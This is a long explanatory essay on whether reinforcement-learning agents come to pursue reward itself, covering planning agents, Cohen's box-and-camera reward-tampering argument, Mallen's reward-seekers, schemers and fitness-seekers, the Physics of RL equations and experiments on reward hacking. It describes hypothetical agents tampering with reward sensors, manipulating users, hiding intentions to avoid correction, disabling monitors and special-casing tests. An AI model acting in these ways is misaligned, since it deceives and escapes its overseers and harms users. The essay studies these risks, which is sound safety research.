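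Brown and Young trained all their agents with PPO, using a small image-processing network, in one kind of maze and in at most two stages. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and earlier goals. Larger systems may also have goals that don't break down into two visible features. As in CoinRun, the agents could pursue reward only by reaching the goal, so the study can't show whether an agent able to predict its own reward would pursue reward instead of the goal.

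## Planning agents that predict their own reward

Some agents choose their actions by predicting how much reward will follow, unlike model-free policies such as those of the CoinRun and maze agents. Turner's 2023 note excluded these agents from his claim. They are the most likely to have reward as their target, but what they pursue still depends on where their predictions come from.

### What the search maximises

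AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and go, chooses each move by searching a tree of possible continuations. Its programmers gave it the rules, so it can work out exactly which position follows each move. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so a neural network trained on earlier games estimates the result from the positions where the search stops. If a line does reach the end, AlphaZero uses the actual result. It averages these values back up the tree and plays the move it has explored most. For most of a game, then, its search maximises the network's estimate of the result.

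MuZero, a successor from 2019, plans without the rules. It learns a model that predicts the reward for each imagined action and the return that will follow from each imagined state. With a discount factor γ, a line of three imagined actions is worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the predicted rewards and v is the predicted return from then on. All four are outputs of the network, so MuZero maximises what its network predicts the reward will be. The real reward function affects the agent only through training.

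Dreamer, another family of agents, learns a similar model but uses it to train a policy on simulated episodes. The model's reward predictor scores those episodes, and a critic estimates the return after they end. When Dreamer acts, its policy, like the CoinRun network, chooses each action without simulating future steps.

Planning alone wouldn't have sent the CoinRun agents to the coin. If MuZero trained on levels where the coin was always beside the end wall, its reward predictor could learn to predict reward at the wall, as the CoinRun critic did. The search would then find a route to the wall. One commenter guessed that a policy trained with Dreamer would behave more like a true reward maximiser than Langosco and colleagues' mouse did, because Dreamer's developers had worked harder at building a maximiser, but the commenter reported no test. Dreamer's imagined episodes could help only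 if the reward predictor had already learned to distinguish the cheese from the corner.

Interest in such agents extends beyond games. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that language-model agents need learned models of the world when real actions are expensive, as in robotics and scientific experiments.

### Gwern's objection and Turner's answer

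Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that Turner's thesis excludes the systems that matter. People plan, reason and search, and he expected any very capable AI to do the same. He described model-free learning as the fallback when nothing smarter is available. He couldn't think of anyone who had claimed that it could produce human-level AI alone, since that would probably take an astronomical amount of computing.

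Another participant thought that leading language models do not explicitly maximise reward, because their developers mostly use policy-gradient methods. The participant added that in the mid-2010s it was natural to expect future AI systems to maximise reward explicitly, because the most celebrated results came from DQN and AlphaGo, which have a component that searches for actions with a high learned value.

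Turner answered that reward isn't the target even in AlphaZero, rather than relying on the exclusion in his note. He argued that AlphaZero's search relies on a network that learned from past rewards, and that this network might track something that correlated with reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree that reward was the target if most of the system's power came from searching directly on the reward signal.

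Gwern replied that the network only saves the search some work, as stored results would, and that with enough time the search would reach the end of every line of play and correct the network's mistakes. He pointed to older Go programs that gave up territory to protect a win when they were ahead, because their search counted only wins and losses, not the margin.

The move a chess program chooses can depend on how far it searches. Suppose its network estimates the chance of winning at 0.7 after capturing a piece and at 0.4 after a sacrifice, but the sacrifice wins by force in five moves. A program that searches three moves ahead captures the piece, while one that searches both lines to the end chooses the sacrifice. Gwern is right about unlimited search, but no computer can search the whole of chess, so a real program retains some of its network's biases. In MuZero, extra search finds plans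 that score better under the learned model, but only further training can correct that model's wrong reward predictions.

Evidence from AlphaZero also can't settle whether planners pursue reward or the task. AlphaZero's tree contains only legal positions, so its search can't cover any way of getting the reward without winning. A planner could search for such ways only if its model included the equipment that delivers its reward.

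### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne considered a planning agent that predicts its own reward in their 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explained their argument at length in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He and Hutter also wrote a short version for general readers in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

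In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the camera's image, and that number becomes the agent's reward. The box removes the problem of measuring what people care about, so any remaining problem must come from something else. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

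Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The box hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls them the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computer than the camera is. The two numbers have always matched, so the agent can't tell from its past which hypothesis is right.

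An agent can weigh such hypotheses with Bayes' rule, as in the design that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, set out:

new weight of a hypothesis = old weight × P(history | hypothesis) / total

The total is the sum of this product over all the hypotheses. If the agent's history is equally probable under the box and camera hypotheses, the odds between them don't change, just as the odds between the coin and the right end of the level didn't change.

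The box hypothesis and the camera hypothesis are both plausible extrapolations of the same reward signal. The first matches what the designers meant, and the second matches how the equipment works. The 2022 argument that training leaves agents with a plausible extrapolation is therefore compatible with either, and the agent's behaviour depends on which one it comes to believe or was built to favour.

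Unlike the CoinRun agents, this agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees, by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the paper shows 1 and the agent receives 1, it can rule out the box hypothesis, under which that result had a probability of zero. Levels with the coin moved would have taught the CoinRun agents what the designers wanted, but this extra evidence leads the agent away from what the designers wanted, because its reward really does come from the camera.

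### What the argument assumes

Cohen lists six assumptions, which in plain terms are:

1. To perform beyond a certain level, an agent has to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and an advanced agent will do so at least as well as people.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will give something up now for information that improves its later choices.
3. It doesn't start out with an enormous bias towards the box hypothesis.
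4. Testing the hypotheses costs little compared with the reward at stake.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions are enough for the agent to run the test and start maximising the number the camera records. With the last two, the result is catastrophic. An agent maximising the probability that the camera records a 1 forever can always raise that probability slightly by guarding against asteroids or people who might interfere. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

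Without the fifth assumption, the agent might run the test and then go back to work. Cohen expects people to switch off any agent they catch tampering, so an agent that couldn't stop them would get more reward by behaving well. People could then learn little from its behaviour about which hypothesis it held.

### When a test is worth its cost

We can work out the value of a test with invented numbers. Suppose the agent cares about its total reward over the next 100 steps. If it does its job, the box shows 0.6 at every step and the agent earns 60 in total. It can instead spend one step writing a 1 on a sheet of paper, earning nothing for that step, and hold the sheet up at the next step while the box still shows 0.6.

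If the camera hypothesis is true, it keeps the sheet there and earns 1 at each of the remaining 99 steps. If the box hypothesis is true, it earns 0.6 at the second step, goes back to work and ends up with 59.4. With probability p for the camera hypothesis, the expected total is

99p + 59.4(1 − p) = 59.4 + 39.6p

At p = 0.5, this comes to 79.2, compared with 60 from working. Testing has the higher expected value whenever p is above about 1.5%, because a failed test loses 0.6 and a successful one gains 39.

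A short horizon reverses the result. With two steps left and p still at 0.5, testing yields 0.8 on average and working yields 1.2. The risk of being switched off can also reverse it. If people might notice the sheet and switch the agent off before it earned anything more, testing over 100 steps would yield more than working only if the chance of this was below about 24%. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent could usually find a less conspicuous experiment that gives up less reward.

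### Whether trained agents would plan this way

The calculation assumes an ideal planner, which training may not produce. MuZero and Dreamer each learn a reward predictor that gives a single estimate for each situation. Neither represents several possible explanations of its reward, so neither would plan to give up reward to test which one is correct. They explore partly by adding randomness to their choices, so they might discover the camera trick by accident.

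Cohen replies that demanding tasks will require something like hypothesis testing, whether or not designers build it in. He imagines an agent that plays one new video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out early what scores points in each game by testing its guesses, and then use the answer. Training that selected for successful policies would favour networks that did some form of this internally. He doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to earn it.

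This reply is strongest for agents that must find out during a task what counts as success. Such an agent has to treat some observation, such as a score or a user's praise, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to tamper with that observation. The reply is weaker for an agent that does one familiar job, since Cohen accepts that a policy for a narrow task could do well without reasoning about what it should achieve. The CoinRun agents received no reward signal during their tests, so they couldn't have corrected their goal by trying the coin. Cohen takes this as a reason to expect agents that don't observe rewards during deployment to be less capable in some settings, but people might still build them.

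He also thinks part of his disagreement with Turner is about words. He would describe a chess program as believing that its reward comes from winning, while others would say it just wants to win. If the program never considers any other source of reward, the two descriptions predict the same moves. His wording emphasises how strong a bias the program needs to ignore every other possible source of reward.

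Cohen responds to the counterexample of evolution by arguing that evolution couldn't prepare humans for sperm banks, which are too recent to have shaped human instincts. A training program with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks and adjust a policy before the policy encountered one. Dreamer's imagined episodes work in roughly this way, but a simulation can correct a policy only if the model predicts the right rewards in it.

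### Whether a bias could favour the box

Cohen accepts that his third assumption fails for chess. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet, a computer and a program that judges the game. The agent would also struggle to test the longer hypothesis using only chess moves. But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job already has the concepts that the camera hypothesis uses, so the hypothesis adds little complexity.

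The further ahead an agent plans, the stronger the bias must be to stop it from running the test. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability, and the camera hypothesis needs 10 more bits than the box hypothesis. The camera hypothesis then starts with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. With the rewards used above, the test is still worth running if the agent cares about more than roughly 1,540 steps. With 30 extra bits, that threshold rises to about 1.6 billion steps. A strong bias could therefore stop an agent with a moderate horizon from running the test, but nobody has measured the corresponding bias in a trained network.

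Designers might try to bias the agent against the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees. In the interview, Cohen considers covering the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that these rewards don't count. The agent could amend the hypothesis to "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button". That version is slightly more complicated, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether many such complications could add up to a large enough bias.

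A bias could also run the other way. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer could simulate. One of these is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that if this hypothesis is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs, and AIXI would then take control of the key if it could. AIXI needs far too much computation to build, so their argument is about what an ideal learner would conclude, and we can't tell from it how closely a neural network would match.

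### Agents that decline to explore

Some agents would refuse to run a test even if it could lose them only a little reward. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it considers credible. In the worked example, testing yields 59.4 at worst and working yields a certain 60, so the agent keeps working even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is 90% likely. Cohen replies to his own counterexample that someone has to build such an agent on purpose, and that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is more likely to produce agents that value information. Pessimism also makes an agent pass up useful new strategies along with harmful ones.

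The 2021 design, called BoMAI, leaves exploration to a person. It works in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards, and it maximises only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. At the start of an episode, it either follows the best plan under its most probable model of the world or lets a separate human mentor choose its actions. The more the agent expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely the mentor is to take over. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the true model of the world is among those it considers, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less.

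Nothing BoMAI causes outside the room can raise its reward before the episode ends, so it has no reason to seize power there. It would still maximise reward inside the room, and Cohen says it might manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, which he considers bad but not disastrous. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs an impossible amount of computation, and its safety depends on a formal assumption about which models of the world the agent will favour.

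Turner had suggested another reason not to explore, that an agent might avoid the reward button to protect its existing goals. An agent that judges plans only by predicted reward has no such goals, so the suggestion fits better if the agent judges plans by values it learned earlier. That possibility became part of a dispute in 2025.

### Byrnes and the "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to build powerful agents that learn mainly from their own experience. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 book chapter, they propose taking rewards from measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or energy use. A neural network would combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For a user who wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would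 then be adjusted according to how satisfied the user was, so that a badly chosen reward could be corrected.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future AI is likely to take this form but expects the plan for controlling it to fail. If an agent is rewarded for the steps counted by a wearable tracker, it could earn more by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. The tracker corresponds to the camera, and the user's fitness to the box. An agent rewarded for user feedback could likewise pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

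Silver argued in a podcast that a system that understood people's distress would change course as soon as it began to cause any, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that such an agent might get more reward by suppressing the signs of distress. He also thinks adjusting the mixture of measurements wouldn't help, because every mixture would reward something dangerous. He supports this with examples and offers to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down. This is a good argument that the problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that every mixture fails. He thinks a workable reward function probably exists, although nobody has found it.

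Byrnes also expects the agent's values to drift from its reward. In the agents he describes, a learned value function evaluates a plan before the agent acts, and the reward function applies only afterwards. He compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would be rewarding, but they judge the plan to be bad, so they never experience the reward. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the reward. An AI system could likewise decide to edit its own reward function, and any correction after the edit would come too late.

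This is nearly the opposite of Cohen's prediction, in which the agent seeks out evidence about its reward and follows it. Cohen's agent judges plans using hypotheses about reward that it keeps revising, so it will tend to find the camera. An agent that instead judges plans using a value function from earlier training may still assign high value to a proxy in new situations, as the CoinRun critic did with the end wall. A real system could combine the two methods, and its behaviour would then depend on how far ahead it searched and how quickly it revised its values.

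Developers can often fix either problem today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent is good enough at planning to foresee the correction and hide its intentions. Limiting the agent to short-term rewards might help, but he thinks this would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He thinks the argument applies much less to current language models, because they get most of their abilities and habits from human text. However, he sees small but growing signs of ruthless behaviour in them as more of their abilities come from reinforcement learning.

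## Training on many tasks and the spread of reasoning about reward

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on large collections of tasks, many of which have their own graders. An agent can do well in this training by learning separate habits for each kind of task, or by learning to reason in every task about what the grader will reward. Chan claimed in 2022 that variety would eliminate proxies and leave reward as the target, but he didn't work out how much variety that would take or what else it would depend on. Two later models, a causal diagram of what training strengthens and a set of equations for how reasoning about reward spreads, address parts of the question.

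### A causal graph for a coding agent

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published their behavioural selection model in December 2025. In this model, an agent's behaviour comes from its cognitive patterns. A cognitive pattern is anything in the network's processing that pushes the agent towards certain actions, such as a wish for high scores or a habit of checking code twice. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. To predict which ones will drive the finished agent, Mallen and Shlegeris look for patterns that lead the agent to act, during training, in ways that make training keep those patterns.

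They draw this as a graph in which each node is something the agent's actions can bring about. For a coding agent, a simplified version is a chain:

code passes the tests → high reward → high return for the actions that wrote the code → the pattern behind those actions has influence in deployment → long-term power

The policy-gradient update links return to influence. Influence in deployment also depends on the developers, who may refuse to release an agent that misbehaves in their evaluations.

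A pattern can aim at any point on the chain. A reward-seeker aims at the reward, while a schemer wants something beyond the end of the chain, such as control over resources decades from now, and seeks influence in deployment as a means to that goal. Mallen also describes "kludges", bundles of narrower drives that aim at things near the start of the chain, such as passing tests or flattering the user.

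Suppose an agent trains on 100 coding tasks, 10 of which have faulty tests that it can pass only by writing the expected answers into its program. An agent that only wants to write correct code passes 90. A reward-seeker works out what the faulty tests check and passes all 100. A schemer does too, because training would weaken it if it scored lower. An agent with a bundle of drives also passes all 100 if one of them is to copy in the expected answer whenever a test contradicts the instructions. Training on these tasks will therefore push the agent away from simply writing correct code, but the rewards don't favour any one of the other three.

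Adding levels with a moved coin got the CoinRun agents to pursue the coin. But Højmark and colleagues point out that adding tasks may not prevent reward-seeking, since an agent that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward on the new tasks too.

### What decides between equally rewarded motives

If several motives earn the same reward, which one emerges depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, meaning everything besides reward that makes a pattern more or less likely to emerge. One is simplicity, which is difficult to measure by counting goals. Another is how often a pattern is active. A wish for reward can guide the agent in all 100 coding tasks, so every successful task may strengthen it, while the habit of copying in expected answers matters only in the 10 faulty ones. This favours reward-seekers and schemers over bundles of drives.

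Mallen's argument for expecting reward-seekers rather than schemers is that a schemer needs extra reasoning. It has to pursue reward only because that serves its long-term goal, and be ready to stop when it no longer does. Training never requires that readiness to stop, so it might fade and leave an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. The argument is suggestive at best, because gradient descent doesn't automatically remove what it doesn't use, and nobody has measured how quickly such reasoning would fade in a large network.

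The mix of motives an agent starts with could also determine how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes an agent with an aligned motive, a misaligned motive and an ineffective one. The aligned and misaligned motives succeed equally often at the training task, but only the aligned one usually succeeds outside training. Each motive's logit changes in proportion to the motive's current probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward.

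Suppose, for example, that the aligned motive has probability 0.2 and the misaligned one 0.1, and that both earn a reward of 1 while the ineffective motive earns 0. The average reward is 0.3, so both successful motives earn 0.7 more than average. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises their logits by 0.14 and 0.07. The aligned motive was twice as likely as the misaligned one before the step and is about 2.15 times as likely after it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that this ratio keeps growing under idealised training. If the misaligned motive had started ahead, its lead would have grown in the same way, and the rewards in training would have looked identical.

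With enough training, a motive that earns more reward overtakes one that had a head start. Geodesic also models an agent that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly, or use a hack that always works. When the hack starts out rare, the agent first learns to do the tasks honestly, but it switches to the hack after enough training. In real training, the agent also learns from a limited sample of attempts, so two runs with the same starting point can diverge if one happens to find a hack early.

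### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

In January 2026, Mallen argued that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously a wider family he calls fitness-seekers. "Fitness", a term from biology, here means how well a pattern's behaviour gets that pattern selected. A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment, or something that directly leads to it, for its own sake. These goals are about as simple as wanting reward, and they don't require a separate long-term aim.

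Some fitness-seekers want a high reward for the whole episode, as reward-seekers are usually pictured. Others care only about the return on their current action. When a language model receives a single reward at the end of its work, as is standard, every action in the episode has the same return, and the two kinds behave identically. Their behaviour can differ when training treats actions within an episode differently, as PPO does by limiting the size of the update for each action separately. Mallen thinks an agent that cares only about its current action might be less dangerous, because it would be nearly impossible to seize power with one action. He isn't much reassured by this, since the agent might still cooperate across actions.

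A deployment influence-seeker aims to be the pattern in use after release, and will give up reward to achieve this. It resembles a schemer but cares about a shorter period, such as the current deployment rather than the following decades. It can be harder to remove than a reward-seeker. In an honest test, a reward-seeker that believes the developers' offer accepts it, even if it expects them to retrain it afterwards, while an influence-seeker declines because accepting would get it replaced. Developers who keep retraining until they see no more reward-seeking may therefore end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer.

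These motives are hard to tell apart in practice. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, researchers discussed a version of OpenAI's o3 model that disobeyed the user's instructions to follow an obvious hint about its score. One commenter thought that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would do this, because a schemer would avoid exposing itself. One of the researchers behind the test replied that a schemer could reasonably expect to get away with it, since developers rarely respond to such a small hack with expensive retraining. A schemer that has made a habit of seeking reward also need not reason about its long-term goal every time. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

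### How each kind acts when reward stops

Suppose the company now releases the coding agent and never trains it again. Mallen accepts that it is unclear what an agent that wants reward would do when no reward is available. It may behave exactly as before, because it can't rule out that it is still in training.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it is still in training. Careful work earns a reward of 1 in training and nothing outside it, while careless work never earns anything. The expected reward is therefore 0.01 for careful work and 0 for careless work, so an agent that wants only reward will work carefully however small the chance is. If the agent also values saving effort at 0.05, whether or not it is in training, it will work carefully only when it thinks the chance of being in training is above 5%.

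Some fitness-seekers might instead always act as if they were still in training, whatever the evidence. Mallen thinks training favours this to some extent, because an agent that wrongly decides training has ended will try less hard and lose reward. But this effect may be weak. If only the evidence available after release is strong enough to convince the agent that training has ended, it never makes this mistake during training, so training can't correct it.

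Even an agent that always acts as if a grader were watching may do poor work on tasks that are hard to check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives the example of AI safety research. A fitness-seeker asked to review a safety plan would try to satisfy whatever checks it expected. It might produce a review that looked thorough but missed the main problem, and it would still be maximising reward on the measure it cares about.

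The other kinds would behave differently after release. An influence-seeker would work well as long as the developers could withdraw it, and might stop once they couldn't. A schemer would look for ways to increase its long-term power, such as disabling the systems that monitor it. A bundle of drives would keep its old habits wherever it met familiar cues, so it might write expected answers into a customer's program. Mallen doubts that such an agent would carry out elaborate plans unlike anything it did in training.

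These predictions assume that the agent keeps the motives it learned in training. Mallen later said that his original account left out how an agent might change its motives by reflecting on them, and that such reflection might be the main cause of what AI systems want. He compared it with the way culture, as well as evolution, shapes what people want. A desire for reward on the current task seems especially fragile, because it gives the agent no reason to preserve that desire in its future self. If one copy of the agent adopts an ambitious goal while working on a large project, it might spread the goal to other copies through shared notes or memory. The causal graph is therefore better suited to predicting an agent's motives at release than its motives after a year of use.

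### The equations in *Physics of RL*

The behavioural selection model gives reasons for expecting a general motive to spread, but no rate. A 2026 essay, *Physics of RL*, supplies one under simplifying assumptions. It sorts every attempt at a task into those in which the agent reasons about its reward or grader and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward on a task is

J = p·S + (1 − p)·L

Here p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward. S is the average reward on those attempts, and L is the average on the rest. The essay calls S the reward-seeking skill. It calls L the local skill because attempts without reasoning about reward rely on habits that may work only on that kind of task. The skill gap is S − L.

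Suppose an agent reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and scores 0.8 on them, compared with 0.5 on the others. Its expected reward is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.503. The training program adjusts the log-odds of such reasoning, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is

p(1 − p)(S − L) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.00297

A step of that size raises p from 1% to only about 1.003%. The skill gap is large, but the agent reasons about reward so rarely that training barely strengthens that reasoning.

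Both skills also improve during training. In the toy model, each skill has its own log-odds, with a gradient that depends on how many attempts use that skill. The gradient is (1 − p)L(1 − L), or 0.2475, for the local skill and pS(1 − S), or 0.0016, for the reward-seeking skill. The updates to p and the two skills are each multiplied by a constant called learnability, which sets how quickly each one changes. If all three constants are 1, the local skill catches up with the reward-seeking skill when p is only about 1.01%. Reasoning about reward then no longer helps and soon becomes a slight disadvantage.

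Training on many tasks can change this outcome through transfer, the share of an update on one task that carries over to another. If there are N identical tasks and a fraction c of each task's update carries over to every other task, the update on each task is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)c. With 100 tasks and 10% transfer, the multiplier is 10.9, and the gradient on the log-odds rises from 0.00297 to 0.0324.

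The table extends the example to different numbers of tasks. It assumes 10% transfer for both the habit of reasoning about reward and its associated skill, and no transfer for local skills.

| Number of tasks | Multiplier | First gradient on the log-odds | Share of attempts that reason about reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00297 | Peaks at about 1.01% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 0.0324 | Peaks at about 1.1% |
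| 1,000 | 100.9 | 0.300 | Passes 50% before the local skill reaches 0.8, then approaches 100% |

The essay defines critical diversity as the smallest number of tasks at which reasoning about reward wins. In this example, it lies between 100 and 1,000. Early in training, the outcome depends almost entirely on the product of the starting share and the transfer multiplier, so if the agent had begun by reasoning about reward in 0.1% of attempts, the same result would have required roughly ten times as many tasks. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern. On a plot of critical diversity against the starting share, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line.

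### When the toy model predicts that it spreads

In the example with identical tasks, adding tasks helps reasoning about reward only because local skills don't transfer. If they also transferred at 10%, all three updates would be multiplied by the same factor. Training would be faster but would have the same result as training on one task, with reasoning about reward in about 1% of attempts. Whether local skills transfer less is an empirical question, and the answer isn't obvious for language models, since a person who gets better at debugging one program usually gets better at debugging others.

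Reasoning about reward must also get more reward than the alternative at some point, either from the start or by improving quickly enough to pull ahead. An early advantage is most likely where instructions are vague or the grader makes mistakes, as with the dishwasher camera that missed cups whose handles faced the wrong way. If the instructions are clear and the grader is accurate, thinking about the grader may add nothing to thinking about the task. The size of the skill gap therefore depends on how nearly training meets Christiano's 2022 condition that the reward match the task perfectly in practice.

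The essay also models tasks that differ from one another. Each task is a point in space, similar tasks lie close together, and transfer decreases with distance. Starting skills and learnabilities vary at random. With up to 10,000 tasks, reasoning about reward still became more common as the number of tasks grew, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. Equal transfer was therefore enough, unlike in the example with identical tasks. The absolute numbers mean little because the author adjusted the distances between tasks to keep the critical diversity within a convenient range.

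Some of the toy model's assumptions probably affect its results a great deal. It assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help the agent when it reasons about reward, but an agent that works out what a grader rewards still has to write the code. The author thinks it would be more realistic to let skill at the task improve reward-seeking skill, and this would make reasoning about reward more likely to prevail. The model also sorts attempts into two kinds, which is crude because an agent might think about the grader for one line and about the problem for the next hundred.

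### Objections to the equations

One commenter wanted the toy model to include how hard each skill is to learn. If reasoning about reward works everywhere and local habits don't, one general skill is easier to learn than hundreds of local ones, so training should favour it even if it is extremely rare at first. But if an agent that reasons about its grader still needs all the local skills, the reasoning is just one more thing to learn, and training should leave it out. The objection can therefore support either outcome, depending on how much of the local skills' work the general skill can do.

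The same commenter considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalises across tasks, but rejected the idea because arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. This is a serious problem for any argument based on the variety of tasks. A habit of reading the instructions carefully and following them would also apply to every task, and the equations would work just as well for that habit. They show that variety can favour general patterns, but to conclude that it favours reasoning about reward, we would also need evidence that such reasoning gets more reward than other general patterns do.

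Learnability could also favour either reasoning about reward or task-specific drives. Another commenter suggested that an agent that thinks about reward may look for effective strategies more actively and apply what it learns more widely, but thought it quite plausible that a drive specific to one kind of task would make the best strategies for those tasks easier to notice.

A commenter also questioned what the essay meant by "reward-seeking". In Silver and Sutton's example, an agent's reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. Such an agent might take over the computer that stores its reward, force the user to exercise, or give sensible advice. The commenter asked whether only the first counted as reward-seeking. The author said it didn't, because an agent that gives good advice could also be a reward-seeker. The essay's distinction is between thinking about the grading process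 and simply taking actions that earn reward. The toy model doesn't specify how an agent thinks about reward, so the agent might consider what the grader wants, what will change its parameters, or what number is stored in a particular place in memory.

The commenter then objected that this distinction conflated whether the agent plans ahead with whether it sees the reward process as something it can change. An agent that forces the user to exercise may plan far ahead without ever considering tampering with the reward, while one that doesn't plan at all could tamper by chance and then repeat it. The equations also don't specify what an agent takes reward to be, so they can't be used to predict what it will do on a new input, even if they are right about how often it will think about reward. An agent that asks what a good grader would want might behave well where there is no grader, while one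 that cares about the number stored in memory might look for a way to change it.

### What experiments have tested

Barzdukas and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to testing the behavioural selection model, and they describe their mechanism as a clean special case of it. They used example transcripts to teach a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

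The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. Training on questions labelled B had the opposite effect. The model clearly could answer both sets, so the rewards had changed which character it expressed. Other language models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and so did a version of the experiment that used two kinds of question instead of labels.

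A larger experiment used six labels and twenty characters, each of which answered questions under a different set of three labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered all three. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others. In another experiment, the labels were years, and each character stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions marked 2025 and then 2026 moved the model to a later cut-off each time, but it never answered a question marked 2027.

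In these experiments, training on more tasks did not produce a policy that answered everything, because none of the characters did. Reinforcement learning strengthened the best of the existing characters. This supports the idea that selection acts on an agent's existing patterns, but it doesn't show that natural training produces patterns this cleanly separated, because the researchers had put the characters in and made each announce its name. The characters also did not reason about graders.

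Højmark and colleagues found some evidence that training on one kind of reward can affect how an agent treats graders more generally. They measured how far a language model's behaviour shifted towards whatever it believed its grader preferred. Versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. The toy model depends on roughly this kind of transfer. However, the training rewarded cheating directly, so the result doesn't show that training on varied ordinary tasks would have the same effect. The researchers expect reward-seeking to spread because it scores well in many environments, and they saw it increase over o3's training, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of task variety from the effect of more training.

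Nobody appears to have published a direct test of critical diversity. *Physics of RL* proposes one using language models small enough to study closely. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a measurable advantage, and use example transcripts to raise the starting share of such reasoning. They would train separate copies on single tasks to measure how much each skill transfers, then train others on increasingly large sets of tasks. If the toy model is right, reasoning about reward should come to dominate from a lower starting share as the set grows. The total amount of training would have to stay the same across sets, because longer runs might produce more reward-seeking regardless of variety.

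## Language models that generalise differently from the same rewards

Two maze agents could finish training on the same goal and still prefer different objects, because one had trained on something else first. With language models, developers can also change the instruction a model reads before each problem without changing how its answers are rewarded. Experiments since 2025 have tested how much a model's later behaviour depends on this instruction.

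### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) asked in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* whether a model could learn to cheat from examples that contained no cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each included one wrong test case among the correct ones. A correct program would fail the wrong test case. The model cheated if it wrote a program that treated a test case specially to pass it.

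To generate the examples, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, because otherwise it would get no reward. It cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to filter out any remaining cheating. They then found two or three more cases by hand. This left 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning the model had written before it.

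They then trained the original model to reproduce these honest answers, but removed the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When they kept the instruction during training, the same kind of honest answers made the model cheat less.

The reasoning is the most likely source of the difference. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its written reasoning, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it saw that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered working around the mistake but wrote the correct program. Most examples were less suspicious, and the researchers judged seven out of ten random ones innocent.

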